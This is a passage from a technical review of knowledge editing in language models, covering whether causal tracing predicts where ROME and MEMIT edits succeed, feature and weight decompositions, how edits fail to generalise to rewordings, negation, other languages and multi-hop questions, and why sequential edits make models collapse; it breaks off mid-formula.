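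When Meng and colleagues averaged their traces over many facts, two places stood out: the MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, and attention in the upper layers, at the end of the prompt. They took this to mean that the MLP layers recall the fact and attention later copies it to where the network uses it. Niu and colleagues found that this division between MLP layers and attention disappeared when they traced grammar, and that many individual facts did not show it either.

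The layer identified also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring edits, traces the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three prompts. The trace points to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Someone who wants to edit a single layer would have to decide which of these results to use.

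Tracing also differs from editing because it restores activity rather than changing weights. A restored state at layer 6 reflects everything the undamaged run had computed up to that point. If restoring it brings "Seattle" back, the information must have been present there, but the weights of earlier layers may have computed much of it.

### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on GPT-J, using 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer. They then made ROME edits at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

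rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.10 to 0.91 has made 90% of the possible improvement, so it scores 0.9.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to be very slightly harder to rewrite at that layer (correlation −0.13). They should have been easier to rewrite there if it helps to edit a fact where it is stored. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, and editing inside that range still changed them.

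Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because most of the variation between layers probably comes from failures at layer 28, the last one tested. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer, which left little for tracing to predict among those layers. The result is better evidence that ROME works at almost any layer than that tracing points to the wrong place. Still, tracing did no better when the researchers measured rewordings and neighbouring subjects, or when they switched to GPT-2 XL or to ZsRE questions. A different localisation method, which sets states to zero instead of restoring them, also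 failed to predict editing success.

Tracing and editing may address different questions, since tracing is used to find what restores a true answer, while ROME inserts a false one. To test this, Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks that resemble tracing in different ways. The table shows these tasks for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Task | Subject's name in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
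|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the answer given to the noised prompt more likely |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning on all five tasks. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. This held even for erasing a fact, the task where its location might seem to matter most.

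The link between tracing and editing success was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning. Tracing added about 3 points there, compared with at most 1.5 in the other experiments, and the result was very unlikely to be chance. The link seems to come from the damaged input, since fact forcing is the only editing task that uses the noised name. Tracing and editing then both depend on which layers can produce the right answer from a corrupted subject. But nobody needs to edit a model so that it understands corrupted names, and even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose one.

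These experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, and Hase and colleagues warn that larger models might behave differently. Tracing may help researchers choose which token to edit, even though it does not help them choose the layer. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and averaged over many facts, ROME works better when it edits the value for that token than for another. However, Hase and colleagues note that they did not test this for individual facts.

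### Storing, reading and overwriting

Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers at a token position, and later layers receive the total. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that contributed nothing to the original answer. A simplified example tracks how much each of three layers adds to the lead of "Seattle" over "Rome".

| Layer | Before any edit | After an edit at layer 6 | After an edit at layer 15 |
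|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | +4 | −6 | +4 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | +5 | −5 | −5 |

Layer 6 supplies most of the original answer and layer 15 supplies none, but editing either layer makes "Rome" the top answer by the same margin. A real network is more complicated because changing one layer also changes what later layers do.

The example separates three questions that people often run together:

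- **Where is the fact stored?** This asks which weights supply it. In the example they are mostly in layer 6.
- **Where does the network read it?** This asks which states carry the information while the network produces an answer, and which later parts use it. Causal tracing mainly measures the first half of this.
- **Where can an editor overwrite it?** This asks where a change can outweigh everything else that affects the answer. A rewrite score measures this.

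Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that the network has gathered over five or ten others, and that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to. However, they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters, and they leave the question open.

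Overwriting a fact can leave the original in place. In the last column of the table, layer 6 still adds 4 points for Seattle. A question that draws on layer 6 without passing through the edited part of layer 15 could bring the old answer back. This is one reason questions that take several steps of recall are a harder test of an edit, and why location may matter more for removing knowledge than for replacing it.

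The same distinction undermines a common way of checking a localisation method. Researchers often change the place they picked and treat the expected change in behaviour as proof that they picked correctly. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined this reasoning using truthfulness, a behaviour rather than a fact. They used Alpaca-7B, a model whose attention is divided into 1,024 parts called heads.

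The researchers first repeated an earlier method, which trains a simple classifier on each attention head's activity to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. As the model answers, the method shifts those heads' activity in the direction typical of true answers. This worked far better on the selected heads than on random ones, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in them.

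Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple push with the best change they could find through training. It was a rank-one weight change, the same form as a ROME edit, and it affected only 16 chosen heads. Editing these heads worked about as well as training attention throughout the model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone. The classifier had not done well on any of those five.

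The earlier difference between selected and random heads therefore came largely from the weak editing method. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be specially connected to how the model rates given answers. For text the model writes itself, the experiment detected no advantage. The study covers one model and one behaviour, but in general, a successful edit at a chosen place is evidence about location only if the same effort fails elsewhere.

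### Choosing a layer by trying them all

Researchers can also skip localisation and test where edits work best. Yang, Tang and colleagues did this for fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They first corrected what they saw as a flaw in earlier comparisons. Editing studies had usually trained a model on one fact until it was learned and then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set repeatedly. With 1,000 ZsRE facts and a version of Llama 3, switching to this order alone raised one method's success from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% on rewordings. Some of the poor results for fine-tuning in earlier studies may therefore reflect the training order.

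Yang and colleagues then took three models with seven or eight billion weights and fine-tuned five parts of each layer separately: the whole layer, its attention, its whole MLP, and the MLP matrices leading into and out of the middle units, which correspond to W₁ and W₂. The Llama model has 32 layers, which gave 160 places to try. In each place they taught the model 1,000 facts, then tested it on the edited questions, on rewordings of them, and on its general ability in mathematics, exam questions and translation.

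The model could learn the new facts almost perfectly in nearly every place the researchers trained, but performance occasionally dropped when they trained a whole layer, all of its attention, or its whole MLP. W₂ was the most stable choice.

General ability and performance on rewordings varied much more, and the best place to edit was different for each. Performance on rewordings was highest after edits to early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and it was better when more of the layer was free to change. General ability was best preserved when only W₁ or W₂ changed, especially in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritised general ability because more varied training examples can improve performance on rewordings. They chose W₂ in layer 22 for Llama, all of layer 23 for Mistral, and W₂ in layer 6 for Qwen, although later layers also gave strong results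 in Qwen.

Yang and colleagues see the result as support for work that questions whether knowledge is localised, but it shows only that many parts of a model can take in a new fact. The old fact could still depend on a few particular weights while training elsewhere overrides them, as in the Seattle example. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to update a model, since they would choose where to edit based on side effects.

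Some evidence still supports using localisation to choose where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares traces with edits in two models that fill in text in any order. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with the traces in both models, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. So localisation methods can agree on where a network recalls facts, and researchers may still not know in advance whether that will help them edit.

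FiDAL, a method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, locates each fact separately before editing it, instead of editing the same layer for every fact. The FiDAL paper reports gains from doing so. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who tested only particular localisation methods. But a method that chooses a layer for each fact should also outperform editing at the best fixed layer, found by trying them all, and not just at a software library's default layer.

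### Splitting activity into features

A layer is a very coarse location, since it contains millions of weights that serve many purposes. A single unit is a finer location, but it doesn't have to have one meaning, and neither does a single weight. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that networks represent more things than they have units by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition. Each unit then plays a part in several unrelated features, and its role depends on the context.

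Sparse autoencoders try to separate the overlapping features. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activity after passing it through a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. If h is the list of numbers at one token position, a common version computes

f = ReLU(E h) and ĥ = D f

where E and D are weight matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the difference between ĥ and h while penalising activity in f. Each entry of f is a feature, and with luck it corresponds to something a person can name. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern that Anthropic amplified came from this kind of analysis.

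Autoencoders show what is active at one point in the network, but not what produced that activity. To study that, researchers use transcoders, which have similar sparse features but learn to imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of copying its activity. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes how replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder forces the computation through a small number of features. The resulting replacement model behaves approximately like the original and is easier to follow.

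Running the replacement model on a prompt makes it possible to draw an attribution graph. *WASD* (2026), which looks for units that are enough to produce a given output, describes the graph as a map of how information flows through the model on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the link from a source feature s to a target feature t:

A = a × w

where a is the activity of the source on this prompt, and w is the strength of its effect on the target through all the layers between them. A source with activity 2 and a strength of 0.3 therefore contributes 0.6. Researchers hold parts of the network fixed so that these contributions simply add up to the target's input, and then remove the negligible links. What remains can show, for example, which features led from a city to its country and from there to a capital.

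These graphs give far more detail than causal tracing, but they have limits as guides to editing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the procedure freezes attention, so a graph does not explain why the model attended to particular tokens. Each graph covers one prompt, and someone has to interpret its features and group the related ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this work with another language model, but tests the method on only 15 reference graphs from a single model, and the grouping ignores each feature's layer and token position. The most important limit for an editor is that the features belong to the replacement model, so knowing that one of them carried the answer does not show which of the original model's weights to change, or by how much.

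### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid that last step by splitting the weights directly into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.

In recent versions, each part is a rank-one matrix, like a ROME edit. A weight matrix becomes a sum of such parts:

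W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The row v₁ᵀ determines which input pattern activates the first part, and the column u₁ is what that part adds to the output. If one part responded only to landmarks and added information about their cities, an editor could change or remove that part without changing the others.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of parts in endless ways, so the hard part is finding a meaningful one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how the methods for doing this have developed. The earliest method picked a fixed number of the most influential parts for each batch of examples. The next learned to predict how important each part is for each input, and so which parts could be removed without changing the result.

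But removing one combination of parts may do no harm while removing another does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search during training for the combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal would do the most damage, and require the decomposition to preserve the network's behaviour even then. If it does, there is better reason to think that the remaining parts produce the behaviour without help from the others. They applied the method to a small language model with 67 million weights. Goodfire, the company that developed the method, reports that it also works on attention, where it found pairs of parts spread across several heads that together make the model attend to the previous token. A search for a single important head could miss such a mechanism.

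Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply the idea to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, by decomposing its activity and weights together. They tie each part of a weight matrix to the features that it reads or writes. This narrows down the possible decompositions and lets them check a decomposition at the matrix itself as well as at the network's final output. They report that editing the resulting parts can change the model's behaviour.

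This is closer to what an editor needs than a tracing effect, because it identifies a specific set of weights and what they do. Wang and Veitch's question about attention heads applies here too. A successful edit to a part labelled "landmarks and their cities" would be convincing if an equally well-designed edit to a random part of the same size failed, or did more harm to other answers.

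## Does an edited network use the new fact outside the test prompt?

Someone who learns that Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan can use that fact in conversations where the sentence they learned it from never comes up. The table shows how they would respond to different prompts if they also knew where the university is and which books Humphrey wrote.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Response of a person who has learned the fact |
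|---|---|---|
| Free-form question | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | Michigan, with nothing false added |
| Rewording | Where did Watts Humphrey go to university? | Michigan |
| Negation | Watts Humphrey did not attend … | Any university except Michigan |
| True or false | Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan. | True |
| Reversed relation | Name a former student of the University of Michigan. | Humphrey is one correct answer |
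| Another language | À quelle université Watts Humphrey a-t-il étudié ? | L'université du Michigan |
| Second fact about the answer | In which city did Watts Humphrey study? | Ann Arbor |
| Subject only implied | Where did the author of *Managing the Software Process* study? | Michigan |

Edited networks give these responses much less often than the early scores suggest.

### Answers in the network's own words

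Many editing tests, including the usual test of MeG, supply the correct words as the network answers, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer consists of the tokens "University", "of" and "Michigan", but the edited network would still begin with "Trinity". The test marks the first token wrong, then replaces it with "University". The network may then predict "of" and "Michigan" correctly and score two out of three. Without teacher forcing, it would have answered "Trinity College". Liu and colleagues explain that no prediction in such a test depends on the network's earlier output, so one mistake cannot lead to another.

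*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this and other conveniences had inflated the scores. The researchers assembled 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections and made one edit at a time, only for questions the model had answered wrongly. Under realistic conditions, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of these errors in a version of Llama 2, while earlier studies had reported about 96%. The new questions explain little of the gap, because average scores on the older ZsRE questions also fell, from 96% to 44%, when the researchers switched to realistic conditions.

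They then varied the conditions separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3. The table lists some of their results, from the most artificial test to the most realistic, as percentages of success on the edited question. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning that changes part of an MLP layer.

| Conditions | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words supplied | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Model's own words, cut off at the length of the correct answer | 96.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
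| Same, with another language model judging the whole answer | 95.4 | 88.6 | 100.0 |
| Same, but the answer runs until the model stops | 47.8 | 46.1 | 20.2 |
| Same, with instructions before the question | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

Most of the drop in scores appears when the evaluation doesn't cut the answer short. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. Another answer started correctly with "April 1st" but then claimed that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. So some edited models score low because they don't produce the new fact, and others because they produce it and then keep generating text. A reader could still use the answer about Röntgen, but not one that contradicts itself.

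Supplying the correct words makes more difference when instructions come before the question. In that setup, MEMIT scored 90.7% with the correct words and 78.6% with the model's own, even with the answer length fixed. Methods that attach a separate memory did worst. One of them, GRACE, scored at least 98% on the new questions in the usual test and less than 2% in the realistic one.

The main experiment used the 10,467 questions that Llama 3 had got wrong. ROME corrected 69% of the answers under realistic conditions and 57% when the researchers reworded the question. Newer work has started to adopt the stricter standard. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses answers that the model writes without help as a core measure.

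### Negated and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect that edits often work through shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone adds noise to a picture of a panda, too faint to change how it looks to a person, so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The noise exploits some quirk of the network. An attacker looks for a small change to the input that forces a chosen output, while an editor looks for such a change to the weights. Success in either case doesn't show that the network has used the meaning of its input.

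The comparison suggests a test for whether edits use shortcuts, though it does not prove that they do. One edit changes the model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the edit only tied her name to the word "English", the model may also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

The way ROME and MEMIT work makes this failure plausible. Their key comes from the name, which the network processes before the word "not", so the edited matrix returns the same value for both prompts. Only later parts of the network can take the negation into account. Both methods choose that value to make "English" highly probable after the ordinary prompt, without penalizing "English" after the negated one.

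Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine methods on two models and four collections of facts, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the percentages for MEMIT on Llama 3. A model that had learned the facts would score high in the first and third columns and low in the second.

| Collection | New answer to ordinary prompt | New answer to negated prompt | Correct true-or-false judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
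| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |

The researchers also reversed the experiment by editing in denials such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". After these edits, the model gave the denied answer ("English" in this case) to 81.5% of ordinary CounterFact prompts. This result is less relevant to normal use, since the methods were designed to insert facts, not denials. But it again suggests that the words between the name and the answer have little influence.

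The Wiki-Counterfact results do not fully support the claim in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that every method collapses on every collection. The edited model rarely completed those negated prompts with the new answer. The problem does appear by a looser measure, because the new answer remained more probable than the old one on 80.3% of the prompts, whereas a person who had learned the fact would rank the old answer higher. The study also lacks a baseline for negation. If the unedited model already tends to complete "is not" with "French", it mishandled negation before the edit, and editing is not the only cause.

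The true-or-false test, which avoids negation, edits a fact into the model and then has it label a statement of that fact, such as "Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology", as true or false. Liu, Xu and colleagues excluded statements that the model labeled true both before and after editing, since these don't show whether the edit worked. After MEMIT's edits, Llama 3 labeled roughly two-thirds of the remaining CounterFact statements true, while a version of Qwen 2.5 labeled only 37.3% true, although it gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary prompts.

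These results show that producing a new answer is a poor test of whether a model can use it. But edits may still be more than shortcuts. Llama 3 often answered "true", and a bare link between "Darrieux" and "English" would not obviously lead a model to do that.

### Reversed relations and ripple effects

A person who learns that a man is Prince's brother also knows that Prince is that man's brother. A ROME edit works in only one direction, so it does not add the reverse fact.

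Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called such consequences ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits, to test them. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings and include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do. It should also name Carminowe as a sibling when the question refers to Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records or by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. It should still list Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling and name the same mother as before.

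In tests on five models, three editing methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of these follow-up questions. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best scores, though still far from perfect. The models could therefore do at least some of the necessary reasoning when the new fact was in the prompt, but often failed to when it came from a weight edit.

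RippleEdits groups reversal with other logical rules, so it does not isolate reversal. The cancer-treatment tests by Thede and colleagues give more direct evidence, though for further training. The average gain from that training fell by more than half when the question reversed the two treatments.

Scores on RippleEdits can also mislead because the benchmark counts only edits that worked, so a method that fails on most edits can still score well on the rest. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested 100 edits from RippleEdits, and between 18 and 99 of them worked, depending on the model and method.

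An edit can carry over to one related fact and miss another, and the reason is not obvious. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether an edit spreads when the edited fact and the related fact have similar gradients, meaning that training on either one would change the weights in similar ways.

### Other languages

An edit made in one language often fails in another, whereas a person who speaks both English and French needs to learn about Humphrey's university only once. Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025) conclude in their survey, *Editing Across Languages*, that ROME and MEMIT work well in a single language but transfer poorly to others.

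Transfer depends most on how closely the languages are related. An English edit is more likely to carry over to Spanish or German than to Chinese or Arabic, and edits made in English generally transfer better than edits made in Chinese or Arabic. A shared script may help a little. Transfer is also more likely when the network represents the subject's name similarly in both languages. This fits how ROME works, because it ties the new fact to a key computed from the subject's name. A name in another script consists of different tokens and can produce a key that overlaps less with the edited one.

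The gap between methods is smaller on stronger models. Durrani and colleagues report that a method designed for several languages beat a multilingual version of MEMIT by more than 25 points on Bloomz-7B, but by less than 10 on the more capable Llama 3.1. They give the best overall rating to X-KDE, which trains a model on parallel texts to carry an edit from one language to another. Supplying the new fact in the prompt has also worked reasonably well across 53 languages. But no method is reliable for every pair of languages, and the comparisons are rough because studies use different tests, many of them machine-translated.

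### When the question only implies the subject

An edited model may state the new fact when asked for it directly but fail to use it when a question also requires a second fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024; later presented at ICML 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

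To find out why, they looked at how unedited GPT-J answers such questions. They multiplied the network's internal state at each layer by the matrix that normally turns the final state into scores for possible next tokens:

s = W_U h

where h is the state at the last token of the question, W_U is the output matrix and s holds the scores. This gives a rough reading of which words the state favours at that layer. The signal for the implied subject ("Spain") peaked at layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer ("Madrid") at layers 21 to 24. When the question named the subject outright, there was no such peak for the subject.

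The order alone does not show that the network uses "Spain" to find "Madrid". Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the state at one layer just enough to suppress the signal for the implied subject, and measured

effect = P(answer) − P(answer | implied subject suppressed)

The answer became less likely when they did this at layers 17 to 19, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. A similar test on the output of the MLP layers pointed to layers 17 to 21. The network appears to recall facts about a named subject in early MLP layers, as it processes the subject's name, but facts about an implied subject in later MLP layers, as it processes the end of the question. MEMIT's edits to this model stop at layer 8, so the later layers can still supply the old answer.

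If this is right, the position of the edited fact should matter a lot. If the edited fact is Spain's capital, the model needs it first to answer "Who is the mayor of the capital city of Spain?", which names Spain, but second to answer "What is the capital city of the country where Barcelona is located?", which only implies Spain. After edits with PMET, a method similar to MEMIT, GPT-J answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before editing, it answered 51% and 42% correctly, so the second kind was not much harder to begin with.

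The proposed remedy, IFMET, edits the network twice. The first edit uses the ordinary prompt, "The capital city of Spain is", and changes early layers. The second uses a prompt that only implies the subject, such as the one about Barcelona, and changes later layers. The fact linking Barcelona to Spain can come from a public database or from the model itself.

On MQuAKE-3K, a set of 3,000 questions that need two to four facts, IFMET raised average accuracy from 17.0% with PMET to 31.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, on questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4%. Writing out the reasoning with PMET alone raised accuracy on these late-fact questions only to 11.9%, even though a model that writes out its steps can name Spain and then recall its capital in the ordinary way.

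Further tests support the explanation. Editing early layers with an indirect prompt, like the Barcelona one, gave no improvement over PMET (15.1% compared with 15.9%), and editing later layers with the ordinary prompt gave little (17.7%). Editing later layers with the indirect prompt, after the usual first edit, gave 28.4%. The early-layer test is the kind of control that Wang and Veitch's work calls for, because it shows that a similar edit to other layers failed.

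After editing with IFMET, the model still failed to answer most questions correctly, and it gave the old answer to 21% of them. But the unedited model answered only 43% correctly with the original facts, so even a perfect edit might not have scored much higher. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because Zhang and colleagues built the extra prompts from facts in the same collection as the test questions. Questions that involve Spain through facts those prompts didn't cover could be harder.

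### Which other beliefs should change?

The right answers are less clear in another example from Cohen and colleagues, in which an edit moves Rome from Italy to France. They count the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change, but a person who heard that France had acquired Rome might expect its residents to keep speaking Italian.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) see this as a general problem. They treat editing as a form of belief revision, the question of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. One classical theory requires the agent to stay consistent and to give up the beliefs that explain least. Philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing which beliefs to give up, but they haven't agreed on one.

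Suppose an editor inserts the fact that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. A consistent model could represent both men as American, both as Canadian, or both as citizens of a third country. The new fact does not determine which, so no one can say what probability the model should give to "Obama is American". Simple corrections can raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places.

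Even when new information is clear, its consequences depend on what else the agent believes. Someone who has seen many ravens, all of them black, might want to know whether every raven is black. If only one object remains unseen and it turns out to be a green apple, the question is settled. If billions of objects remain unseen, they learn almost nothing from seeing the apple. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and a researcher needs to know a model's background beliefs to judge its conclusions.

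Edits also usually come without context, since the editing method gets only a prompt and a new answer. A person told that the Space Needle is in London could ask who said so, or whether someone had moved it.

To separate these difficulties from plain failures, Hase and colleagues created a setting where they could calculate the right response to an edit. They used real names and relations from Wikidata, a public database, to generate sentences about a partly invented world, and trained a language model on them from scratch. Some properties in this world made others more likely. For example, if 80% of the students at an architecture school became architects, an edit stating that someone studied there should raise the model's probability that this person is an architect to about 80%, unless the training data included other relevant facts about them. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities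 on new evidence, gives the exact figure.

The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones, so edits can fail to spread even where there is a clear standard for how far they should. The test used a simplified world, and large models trained on ordinary text might behave differently.

### Is a narrow correction enough?

People who edit models can reply that many uses do not require any of this. A company that wants its assistant to name the new chief executive needs only that answer to be correct. Some points from Hase and colleagues support this reply. They note that a rational agent should not spend all its effort keeping its beliefs coherent. They also discuss the view that a language model is more like a database than an agent, which would make the people who maintain it responsible for its consistency.

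This is a good answer to the disputed cases, because the company does not have to decide what would follow if Obama and Trudeau were compatriots. But most of the failures described above involve questions whose answers nobody disputes, and even a narrow correction has to work when the question is reworded, since customers do not know which wording the editor used. On CounterFact, whose facts are simple, editing with ROME produced the new answer for 88% of the edited prompts under the realistic conditions used by Yang, Sun and colleagues, but for only 49% of rewordings.

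An edit is most likely to be reliable enough when a program always sends the same question and accepts only a short answer. ROME reached 95% when the researchers cut the answers to the right length. But if the wording never changes, a lookup table would do the same job without changing the network.

A narrow correction can also introduce a contradiction. Before the edit, the model in the Spain example gave Madrid as the capital however the question was worded. Afterwards, it answered Hartford when the question named Spain but still answered Madrid when the question mentioned Picasso. When the new fact is true, the edit still helps people who ask directly, but it makes the model less consistent, and a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether it is current.

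## How many edits can a network take before it breaks down?

Most of the tests described so far undid each edit, or batch of edits, before making the next. Keeping the earlier edits while adding new ones is called sequential editing. Networks of about eight billion weights have broken down after fewer than ten edits with one method and kept working after 10,000 with another.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

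Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one ZsRE fact at a time. The model answered questions in its own words, and a larger language model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of edited questions for which the model gave the new answer after different numbers of edits. The full sequence contains more than 1,000 edits.

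| Method | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

MEND had failed by the tenth edit. ROME lost nearly everything between the tenth and fiftieth edits, while MEMIT stayed above 70% for 500 edits and then dropped to zero. By the end of the sequence, models edited with these three methods also got every unrelated question wrong. The breaking point may differ between runs. In another experiment on the same model, which added a search system to each method, MEMIT was already at zero after 500 edits.

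Suresh and Hariharan credit Gupta and colleagues (2024) with first describing this pattern, in which forgetting is gradual at first and eventually catastrophic. The gradual forgetting occurs because each edit also slightly changes the outputs for overlapping keys, and these changes add up.

The sudden breakdown probably involves feedback, because an editor computes each change from a network already altered by earlier edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that keys, and the gaps between current and target values, can grow along with the weights. Larger gaps require larger edits, which make the weights larger still. In one of their experiments, a version of MEMIT worked for thousands of edits until, at around the 6,000th, the model's weights grew sharply and its ability to classify the sentiment of a sentence fell.

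### Two edits to the same subject

Edits about the same subject can interfere with each other long before a network collapses. ROME and MEMIT derive their key from the subject's name, so edits to Humphrey's university and his birthplace have almost the same key, and a single value has to encode both facts.

The earlier MEMIT example shows the difficulty. With the covariance of old keys set to the identity, MEMIT moves the value for the key (1, 0) halfway to its target. Suppose two edits share this key, and one requires a shift of (2, 0) while the other requires (0, 2). Made separately, they would produce shifts of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but in one batch they produce a single shift of (0.67, 0.67). Each fact gets a third of the shift it needs, along with an unrequested shift in the other direction. A shift of (2, 2) might have served both facts, but the formula treats them as competing targets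 for one key. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *MEMIT-Merge*, that addresses this conflict.

The problem remains when the edits are made one after the other. With ROME, each new value replaces the previous one, so the earlier fact survives only if the search for the new value happens to preserve it.

AlphaEdit penalises changes to the values of previously edited keys, which protects the first fact but hinders writing the second. If the same penalty were added to MEMIT in the example, the first edit would move the value halfway to its target, the second a third of the way and the third a quarter. This makes it harder to update facts that keep changing, such as who holds a public office.

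News about an event often requires several edits to one subject. Ren and colleagues split each event in the ELKEN collection into separate facts. For example, a report that Pete Townshend is studying philosophy at the Royal College of Art became one edit about his degree and another about his college. After all the edits, a Llama model edited with AlphaEdit answered 14% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 7% before editing and 53% when a search system supplied the reports as text. Ren and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of capturing relations between several entities by changing weights. Conflicts over shared keys may also have contributed.

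### Small shifts in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a more general explanation of collapse, based on a layer's state, which is the list of numbers the layer produces (4,096 of them in the Llama model). They record the state for many prompts and use a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, to find perpendicular directions along which the recorded states vary. Each direction has a singular value, s, which is larger the more the states vary along it.

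With n recorded states, the typical size of a state's component along a direction is s/√n. If an edit shifts the state by c along that direction, the relative change is

R = √n |c| / s

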